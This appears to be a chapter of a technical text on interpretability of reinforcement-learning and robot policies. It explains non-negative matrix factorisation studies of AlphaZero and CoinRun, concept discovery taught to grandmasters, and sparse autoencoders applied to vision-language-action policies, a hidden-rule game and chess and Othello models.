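Factorisation, an alternative to clustering, describes each state as a sum of parts. A Seaquest state with low oxygen and a diver aboard can share one part with other low-oxygen states and another with other diver states. Researchers have used factorisation to study the chess program AlphaZero and an agent that plays a platform game, and most of the parts they could interpret corresponded to concepts people already had words for. A later study of AlphaZero therefore searched for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

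### How non-negative matrix factorisation works

Put the recorded activations in a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ WF.

F has K rows, called factors, and each factor is a pattern of activation across the units. Each row of W holds K weights, which give the amount of each factor in one input. No entry of W or F may be negative. Within that limit, the algorithm looks for the matrices that minimise

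‖A − WF‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the recorded activations and their reconstructions. A common procedure starts from random matrices, improves W while holding F fixed, then improves F while holding W fixed, and repeats until little changes. As with k-means, the result can depend on the start.

NMF allows only non-negative numbers, which suits many networks because their layers end with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. This limit also makes the factors easier to interpret, since one factor can't cancel part of another, as it can in principal component analysis, an older way to compress data. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of work mainly on image networks, reports a comparison of k-means, principal component analysis and NMF in which NMF gave the most interpretable concepts.

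Suppose a layer has three units and we record three Seaquest states (the numbers are invented):

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, no diver | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Diver, plenty of oxygen | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Low oxygen and a diver | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With K = 2, NMF can reproduce the table exactly. The factors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and the weights of the three states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third state is the sum of the other two. K-means with two clusters groups the second and third states around the centre (1, 3, 1.5), with a total squared error of 2.5. The third state then counts as a diver state, and the description omits its low oxygen.

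K-means is a special case of matrix factorisation, as the review explains. Each row of W must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the rows of F are the cluster centres. NMF drops this restriction on W, so its parts can overlap.

Without the first state, oxygen runs low only when a diver is aboard. The factors above still fit with zero error, but so do (0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 2), which a person would label "diver" and "diver with low oxygen". Minimizing the error therefore doesn't favor the pair that separates the two properties. For the same reason, NMF could easily combine the ball and the enemy's paddle in ordinary Pong into one factor.

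The size of a weight is also a poor measure of importance by itself, because doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the product unchanged, so importance has to be measured separately. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, 2025) describes methods that perturb the weights and record how much the model's output varies.

Networks that process images or boards produce a grid of activations, with a list of numbers, called channels, at every location. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) flattens the grid, so every location in every image becomes its own row of A. Each factor is then a pattern across channels, and its weights form a heat map that a researcher can lay over the image. Once F is fixed, a new image needs only new weights, which *CRAFT* (2022) finds by solving a small least-squares problem.

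### What the probes found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and predicts the result, with a search that uses the network to evaluate many possible continuations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies the network without the search. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations.

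They began by training a sparse linear probe for each concept at every block and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and from 116 functions they wrote themselves for features such as pins and forks. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. For a few concepts, the probes explained almost none of the variance at any block or point in training. The concepts that probes predicted badly often involved pawns.

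Probe accuracy for threats and some measures of material peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network probably uses these quantities for later calculations and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a researcher who examines only the last layer, as most of the clustering studies did, could miss them.

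McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probes' predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the true one. In 12 of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the coming capture, but AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of one, so its network does. The researchers hadn't listed a half-finished queen exchange as a concept, and found it only by looking at what the errors had in common. This suggests that researchers who start with a fixed list of concepts should at least examine the cases it fits worst.

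### Reading 720 factors

McGrath and colleagues added NMF because their probes risked "overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set" and could bias their view of the network towards those concepts. For each block, they built a matrix from 10,000 random positions with one row for each square of each position, giving 640,000 rows of 256 channels. They then computed 36 factors per block, 720 in all, and published pictures of the factors' weights on 50 positions.

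Some early factors were easy to interpret. One showed the squares to which the player's pieces could move diagonally. In the first block it covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right, and later blocks extended it. This is expected because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's long diagonal. A matching factor showed the opponent's diagonal moves.

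A factor in the third block was more complex. Its weight on each square tracked how many opposing pieces could move there, which a player needs to know before starting an exchange. Another factor appeared to mark the player's possible moves, with larger weights on better ones, such as capturing an undefended queen.

Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: 36 may be the wrong number of factors, the later activations may no longer line up with the squares of the board, or the later factors may be too complex to understand without understanding the earlier ones first. The second possibility would undermine the pictures, because drawing a weight on the square e4 assumes that the activations there concern e4 and the pieces around it. The network's design encourages this alignment but doesn't enforce it. If a late block used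 the e4 position to store something about the whole board, the picture would look like noise even if the factor had a simple meaning.

Even the descriptions of the readable factors are hypotheses. They held for most of the 50 positions, but McGrath and colleagues say that only a quantitative test could show whether they are right, ideally one that intervenes on the input. They add that such tests are hard in chess because one concept can't be changed without affecting others. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state it would never reach in play.

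NMF removed the need to list concepts in advance, but every factor the researchers could explain was something a club player knows, such as moves, attackers or loose pieces. AlphaZero's early blocks may compute familiar things. Or people may only recognise a factor when it matches an idea they already have, in which case any new knowledge would be in the unexplained factors. We can't tell which is right from the 720 factors.

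### Objects in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps from left to right, avoiding buzzsaws, enemies and lava, to collect a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent for about two billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. The agent's network takes a single small image and outputs a probability for each possible action and a value, which here estimates the chance of reaching the coin.

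They first applied NMF to activations from the third of five convolutional layers, collected over a few thousand frames. They labeled each of the 16 factors by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", but others combined unrelated things, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one ended in a question mark.

Factors of this kind show what a layer responds to, whether or not the response affects anything. Hilton and colleagues therefore also factorised attributions, which measure how much each activation contributes to the value. If a is the layer's activations and F(a) is the value the rest of the network computes from them, the attribution is

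∫ ∇F(αa) dα ⊙ a, with α running from 0 to 1,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The calculation raises all the activations from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect along the way, so the attributions sum to F(a) − F(0). Some are negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

With only four factors, this version picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues found these more relevant to the game than the first four factors from plain activations. They noted that most factors were close to a single channel. In this network, then, NMF mainly selected channels that already had a fairly clear meaning, which is easier than separating mixed ones.

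The factors helped to explain some errors. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value had predicted. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw when it was crouching, grey-blue against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did. A list of concepts written in advance would probably not have included the crouching agent's resemblance to a buzzsaw.

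### Blinding the agent to one object

Hilton and colleagues then tested two factors by editing the network. For a factor v, they computed the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

which removes the component along v from any vector and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the rest of the network could no longer receive anything along v. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels, and the researchers recorded what caused each failure.

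| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the rates of other failures roughly unchanged. The second edit also increased failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These results are much better evidence than a label on a set of image patches, because the edits change the agent under study, as in the Sokoban experiments, and cause the failures expected from the label.

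The edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit them in 32.2% of levels. The edited agent hit visible buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, about two-fifths of the way from the original agent's normal rate to its rate with invisible ones. Repeating the edit raised this to about half, and going further harmed other abilities. The network therefore has other ways to detect buzzsaws that the factor doesn't include, so a real factor can still be only part of how an agent represents the thing the factor is named after.

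The coin factor is more troubling. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. If it is somewhere else, Hilton and colleagues' published agent usually ignores it and runs on to the end. The label "coin" was accurate for the training levels, and according to the attributions, coins raised the agent's value estimate, but the agent had learned to reach the end of the level.

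Hilton and colleagues had described how attribution can mislead in this way. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. Attributions show how a particular network splits the credit, and the split may be arbitrary. The attributions were also for the value, while a separate output determines the actions. The researchers blinded the agent to buzzsaws and enemies but did not try the coin. Blinding it to the coin would probably have made little difference, given how the agent behaves when the coin is moved, and that result would have been a useful warning.

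### Why varied training levels mattered

The same study found that the share of factors people could interpret depended on how many levels the agent had been trained on. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels. Two researchers, who were not told which agent was which, judged whether each factor made sense. On average, 20% of factors did for agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% did for those trained on 100,000. Over the same range, success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%.

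The researchers propose that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them, and the factors found in such an agent focused on background objects that happened to mark its progress. In the main agent, the interpretable layer was the one that located objects, whose positions the game randomises. Earlier layers seemed to store memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixed objects in ways the researchers couldn't decipher. The coin fits this idea, since the game never randomised its position relative to the end of the level.

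Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their raters often disagreed about whether a factor was interpretable, which suggests that the judgment depends partly on the rater. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the factors interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

### From factors to a readable policy

If factors describe an agent well, a simpler policy should be able to use them as inputs. In a related approach, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) distills a policy into an interpretable one based on concepts. A distilled policy that used NMF factors would have the same form as the concept bottlenecks of SCoBots, but its concepts would come from the network rather than from a designer.

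Such a policy needs at least two measurements: its fidelity (how often it chooses the same action as the original network) and its score when it plays by itself. A policy can do well on one and badly on the other, because a few disagreements at critical moments can lose a game, while many disagreements between equally good moves don't lower its score.

It is also hard to tell why fidelity is low. Plain NMF chooses factors that reconstruct the activations, without using the agent's actions. A faint pattern that decides between two moves may therefore end up in the remainder, A − WF, which is missing from a policy that takes only the weights as input. Pravetz similarly lost the ball's speed and direction when he reduced his Breakout agent's activations to cluster numbers. Factorising attributions to the action probabilities might help, because a small activation that changes the action would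 then have a large entry, but those attributions can assign credit arbitrarily, as in the coin example.

### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge in AlphaZero and learn something new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including several researchers from the earlier study, took up that question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They divide knowledge into what both people and the machine have, what only people have, and what only the machine has, and argue that most interpretability work covers only the first.

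They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and minimal, with irrelevant information removed. They represent each concept as a direction v in the network's activations at one layer, so the amount of the concept in a position with activations z is v·z.

NMF looks for patterns that recur in single positions, but Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that motivate a plan, which unfolds over several moves. They found these by comparing lines of play. AlphaZero's search explores many continuations from a position and comes to prefer some over others. Let z⁺ be the activations at a position on a preferred line, and z⁻ those at the corresponding position on a rejected line. The method then looks for the v with the smallest

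‖v‖₁, such that v·z⁺ is greater than v·z⁻ along the lines.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it drives most entries to exactly zero, which is how the method enforces minimality. Each concept has its own convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. The random starts that affect k-means and NMF therefore matter much less, although the choice of positions and lines still determines which values v can take.

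Used this way, the search has to find a vector that distinguishes the lines AlphaZero prefers from those it considered and rejected, whereas a factor from the factorisation study can describe anything the network computes, including things that never affect a move. But separating the lines doesn't by itself make v the reason for the preference. Preferred and rejected lines may differ in many ways at once, and the optimisation selects the sparsest direction that separates them. If two explanations separate the lines equally well, it selects the one that needs fewer units, even if AlphaZero uses the other.

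### Filters for novelty and teachability

Many of these vectors would describe ordinary chess, or nothing much, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The novelty filter compares the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games with its activations on human games. It keeps a vector only if the vector contains information found in the space spanned by the AlphaZero-game activations and missing from the space spanned by the human-game activations. Schut and colleagues note that the human games were more varied as inputs, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't explain the difference. Because the filter compares only games, an idea that strong players understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

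The teachability filter uses another AI agent as a student that starts with no knowledge of the concept. The concept is kept only if learning it helps the student with a later task. This tests the concept's usefulness objectively before a human expert spends time on it. The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each with a position and AlphaZero's solution, and mapped how each concept related to ones that people had already labelled.

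In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Strong players know every element of the plan, but the judgement that it applies in this position seems new. Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combined known ideas in ways that break with traditional principles.

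### What the grandmasters learned

Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's choices, and then took another test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

This is a stricter test of a discovered concept than asking people whether a cluster looks consistent, because the players had to apply the idea and the concepts had no names that could prompt the expected answer. The test also needs no verbal description, since an expert can generalise from examples without putting the rule into words.

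The evidence is still thin. Only four grandmasters took part, and each was compared with their own earlier performance, so practice with the puzzles could explain some of the improvement. A player might also have learned that AlphaZero often plays quiet regrouping moves and guessed accordingly, without understanding the particular concept. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable proxy for good play in chess because the program is much stronger than any person, but most other domains have no comparable authority. The result also doesn't show that the grandmasters went on to win more games.

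The filters are poorly suited to finding an agent's faults. For example, the teachability filter would discard the error of the network that mistook a crouching agent for a buzzsaw, because the error helps with no task and a student would gain nothing from it. Schut and colleagues mention research indicating that AlphaZero is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a position designed to make a system fail. A search for useful concepts is unlikely to find the cause of that weakness.

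Worse, a shortcut might pass the filter. A student that learned to follow the enemy's paddle in standard Pong would score very well, so that rule would count as useful, teachable knowledge. An auditor could reverse the filters by searching for directions that separate an agent's failures from its successes, or for concepts that help a student in training but hurt it elsewhere. The grandmaster study did neither because it had a different aim.

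### The six choices in factorisation

1. Data. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero on positions from human games, which kept the test set fixed while the network changed. But a concept that matters only in positions that people never reach would hardly appear there. Schut and colleagues needed AlphaZero's own games to look for such concepts.
2. Layer. Hilton and colleagues could read one layer out of five, and they had helped to create it. They simplified a standard network from 12 convolutional layers to five, which gathered the object detectors in one place. An existing agent won't have had this preparation.
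3. Objective. Squared error favours patterns that are common and strong. In the frame where the agent took itself for a buzzsaw, much of the attribution fell outside all the factors, probably because each frame counts equally and one strange frame has little influence. So NMF fits unusual moments worst, and those are often the ones an investigator cares about. All these methods also assume that a concept is a straight direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss concepts that the network encodes in other ways.
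4. Number of concepts. McGrath and colleagues used 36 factors at every block, although nothing suggests that each block computes the same number of things. The search-based method has no K, but the thresholds in its filters decide how many vectors survive. Sparse autoencoders, the next method, allow thousands of directions and limit how many can be active at once.
5. Inspection. McGrath and colleagues described only a handful of the 720 factors and put the rest online for others to examine. People naturally report the ones they understand, so published examples give too favourable an impression of how readable a network is.
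6. Names. The strongest examples can mislead. Every patch for the CoinRun factor labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but the factor often responds to platforms without one. Position matters too. The coin factor also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed, so the same factor had one meaning in the corner and another elsewhere on the screen. Flattening the grid hides this, because NMF no longer knows where each row came from.

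## Training sparse dictionaries on policy networks

Factorisation describes an agent's activations with a few dozen parts. A sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary of many thousands of directions but describes each input with only a few of them. Researchers developed the method mainly for language models, then applied it to networks that play games or control robots. One dictionary reproduced 99.9% of the variance in a robot policy's activations, yet the robot failed every task when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced those activations.

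### Superposition

The simplest way to interpret a neural network is to examine one neuron, a single unit of a layer, at a time. This often seemed unworkable because, according to the AI company Anthropic (2023), many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why a neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, with only a little interference between them as long as few concepts are present at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of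 a language model reading the word "Canada", where the activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and so on. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so its activation alone doesn't show which of them is present.

If networks work this way, a complete dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons. The 36 factors that McGrath and colleagues computed for AlphaZero's 256 channels would be far too few.

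### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activations of one layer on one input. An encoder computes the strength fᵢ of every feature in a single step:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

A decoder then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the matrix W, the offsets b and c, and all m directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

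The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, so a feature stays at zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features. As in NMF, strengths can't be negative, but here the directions can have negative entries.

What researchers really want to limit is L0, the number of features active on an input. Gradient-based training can't minimise a count directly, because a slight change in a feature's strength usually leaves the count the same. The L1 penalty is a substitute, and it has the side effect of making active features weaker than they should be. Several variants try to avoid this:

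- A gated autoencoder decides which features are active separately from how strong they are.
- p-annealing, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced, raises each strength in the penalty to a power p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. This brings the penalty closer to a count.
- JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.
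- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

### What the sparsity setting decides

Whichever variant they use, researchers must decide how many features may be active. Many treat this choice as a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that it also determines which concepts the dictionary learns.

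Training a sparse dictionary can merge two concepts that usually occur together. In an invented example from Pong, suppose a network represents "ball high" and "enemy high" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are nearly always present at once. If only one feature may be active, a dictionary with the two correct directions can reproduce only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. A dictionary with a single mixed direction, "ball and enemy high", leaves no error when both are present, so training will push the dictionary towards it. An L1 penalty also favours the mixture, because the mixed feature needs a strength of about 1.4, while the two separate features need 2 in total.

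Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The autoencoder recovered the true features when it was allowed 11 active features, but learned only mixtures of them when it was allowed five. With the limit at five, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary, so selecting the dictionary with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one. Allowing 18 active features also produced mixtures, but many of the learned features were still correct.

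A limit that is too low also causes problems for concepts that tend not to occur together, because the feature for one acquires a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains some "not Harry Potter".

They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active features, and propose choosing the number at which the learned directions are least similar to one another. This method found the right number on artificial data, and on a small language model it agreed with the number at which probes worked best. The right number probably also differs between kinds of network. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that a network trained on the board game Othello used far more features at once than language models do, and more as the board filled up.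 A number borrowed from language models could easily be too low for a game-playing agent.

### Dictionaries for two robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Its features are harder to interpret than a language model's because each small movement means little on its own, whereas a researcher can read the texts that activate a language-model feature.

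*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. One, OpenVLA, is a single large network. The other, π0.5, has a vision-language backbone that processes the images and instruction, and a smaller "action expert" that produces the movements. The researchers recorded activations from 50 attempts at each task and trained a BatchTopK autoencoder for each layer and suite they studied, with an average of 64 active features.

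They then replace the real activations x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ and let each policy act. This measures closed-loop success, where the robot's movements determine what it sees next.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
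| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Variance explained is the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, but here it did not predict behaviour. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the dictionary explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeded. At the last layer of the action expert studied, the dictionary explained only 95.9%, yet success stayed at 97.2%.

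This is partly because variance is a squared quantity, so leaving 0.1% of it unexplained means an error about 3% of the activations' typical distance from their mean. Like NMF, a dictionary can also lose a faint pattern that determines which of two movements the agent makes, with little change in its score.

Jin and colleagues attribute the rest to how the two policies produce movements. OpenVLA encodes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. A small error can change which bin is chosen, particularly if it enters at an early layer and grows through later ones. The wrong movement then changes what the robot sees, and errors accumulate from step to step. In most failures the arm almost stopped moving, so the image stayed the same and the policy kept the arm still. By contrast, π0.5 outputs a sequence of continuous movements, so a small error in the network tends to cause only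 a small error in the motion.

This explanation fits the pattern across OpenVLA's layers, where the last layer, closest to the output, did best. But the policies differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the output format.

The result means that a dictionary's features can be inadequate concepts for describing a policy even when the dictionary looks nearly perfect. An explanation of OpenVLA that uses only its layer-16 features would describe a policy that can't do any of the tasks. Jin and colleagues used layer 31 for their remaining OpenVLA experiments, but reconstruction at that layer still eliminates about half of the policy's successes.

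### Finding events in the arm's motion

Jin and colleagues had up to 32,768 features per dictionary, and every test required a slow simulation, so they needed a way to choose which features to test. They looked for features that change when certain events happen in the task, and they defined those events without using the features.

1. Find key moments. An algorithm called Automatic Waypoint Extraction takes the path of the robot's hand and finds the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay close to the whole path. This gave about four to seven key moments per attempt, typically where the hand changed course.
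2. Group them into events. For each task, they clustered the moments by what the camera showed, where the hand was, whether the gripper was open, and how far the attempt had progressed. They discarded any cluster that appeared in fewer than half of the attempts.
3. Score the features. For each event at time t, they compared a feature's strength over the five steps before and after with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for a template q is

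   max(0, Σ q(δ) f(t + δ)), with δ running from −5 to 5.

   Each template sums to zero, so a feature that is constantly strong scores nothing.

They compared this event-aligned ranking with three others: average strength near events, average strength over the whole task, and a random choice among features that were ever active.

The method finds only events that show in the arm's path. If an object slips out of the gripper while the arm carries on, or the policy switches its attention to a different object without changing course, the method may identify no key moment. A feature that responds to the slip then gets no credit for it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding signals from contact, force and object motion. Discarding rare clusters has a similar effect, because an event that occurs only in failed attempts will often appear in fewer than half of them. Both choices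 favour the normal stages of a successful task, such as approaching, grasping and releasing, over the faults an auditor would look for.

### Switching features off

To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiplied its strength by a factor α and added only the resulting change to the real activations:

x′ = x + (α − 1)fᵢdᵢ.

Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and values above 1 amplify it. The part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce is unchanged, so these tests avoid the damage that full reconstruction did to OpenVLA. The tests switched off, one at a time, the top five features of each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5.

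| Part of the policy | Normal success | Event-aligned | Strong near events | Strong over the task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, looking for features that change at events clearly helped. The event-aligned features accounted for a 19-percentage-point drop in the policy's performance, compared with about four points for features that were merely strong. The different rankings by strength had nearly the same features as each other but included almost none of the event-aligned ones.

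In the action expert, switching off almost any high-ranking feature ruined the policy, so ranking features by events had no advantage there. Switching off a single feature in the backbone had little effect. Removing 16 random features together from its first layer cut success on one suite from 97.8% to 8.0%, but the same edit at the deepest layer tested changed little.

Further tests suggest that the features are less specific than their event scores imply. Jin and colleagues took features that scored highest for an event in one task and suppressed them in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, and results for the action expert were similar. The features seem to be involved in manipulation generally rather than in a specific action such as grasping a particular bowl. The effect also depends on how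 long a feature is suppressed. On tasks that the unmodified π0.5 had completed, switching off one action-expert feature for the whole attempt reduced success to 16.7%, while switching it off only for the last 30 steps before the usual finish reduced it to 71.1%.

Amplifying features sometimes changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. With one feature at 1.5 times its normal strength, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and succeeded in all 30 trials. Amplifying another feature on a different task made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. The first feature came from the random sample, not from a ranking. When the researchers gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction, amplifying a feature that had raised the bowl in an earlier experiment did not make the robot lift it. The feature can adjust a movement already under way, but there is no sign that it stands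 for "lift the bowl".

They also tested a physical robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the action expert's last layer made the arm stop farther from the chips named in the instruction, but didn't reliably control which colour it approached. The researchers kept the edits small because larger ones could have caused dangerous movements.

In the most important control, Jin and colleagues tested whether the dictionary was needed by comparing a partly suppressed feature (α = 0.6) with changes of the same size along directions found in other ways. In the action expert's last layer, suppressing the feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Changes along a direction from principal component analysis reduced it to 79.5%, along a single coordinate of the activations to 83.0%, and along a direction chosen from a random set to 89.0%. The confidence intervals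 for the feature and the principal component overlap. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a detectable effect. The dictionary therefore found directions that affect the action expert's performance, but principal component analysis, a much older and simpler method, did about as well.

### A rule game with eight known concepts

Robot tasks don't come with a list of the concepts a policy ought to contain, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has found the right ones. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough to have such a list. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sees a board of nine objects and puts them one by one into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the game accepts or rejects each move. The two possible rules assigned every shape to different buckets, so the response to the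 first move always revealed which rule applied. The trained agent tried one rule and switched to the other after a rejection.

Tan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the agent's activations when it made decisions. They scored its features against eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets the agent might choose. A feature's precision for a concept is how often the concept is present in decisions where the feature is active. For each concept, they took all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured recall, which is how often at least one of those features was active in decisions where the concept was present.

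Recall was 1.000 for buckets and 0.785 for shapes. But when any of a bucket's features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature had different false positives and the group combined them all. The training objective also had an extra term that rewarded the features for predicting the agent's action scores. The bucket is part of the action, so some of the agreement with the bucket concepts probably comes from the objective.

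The most interesting feature was active at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues read this as the agent testing one rule before it knows which applies. The score covers only shapes and buckets, so a person had to find this feature by looking. Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations without changing any feature inside the agent, so we don't know whether the agent uses this one.

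### Chess and Othello dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues had used a much longer list two years earlier. They studied two networks trained to predict the next move in chess and Othello games. The training records contained only moves, but the networks had learned to keep track of the pieces. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and looked for features matching statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such statements, one for every type of piece on every square.

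Two scores measure how well a dictionary's features capture the state of the board. Coverage finds the best-matching feature for each statement about the board and averages the quality of the matches. Board reconstruction takes every feature that is at least 95% precise for some statement and tests how well these features together recover the whole board. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
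|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights did far worse, with a chess reconstruction score of 0.01. The autoencoder's two scores probably differ because many features respond to common arrangements of pieces. Such a feature is precise about each piece in the arrangement but misses the same piece elsewhere, so it helps reconstruct the board but doesn't match any single statement well. Other features were more abstract, including one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

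These scores improved on reconstruction error. For example, they showed a benefit from larger dictionaries that the older measures did not. But they again define success by the designer's list of concepts. A feature for a chess idea that nobody had listed adds nothing to coverage, however important it is to the network. The probes score nearly perfectly because the researchers trained them on the answers, so there would be no reason to train a dictionary if the goal were to match the list.

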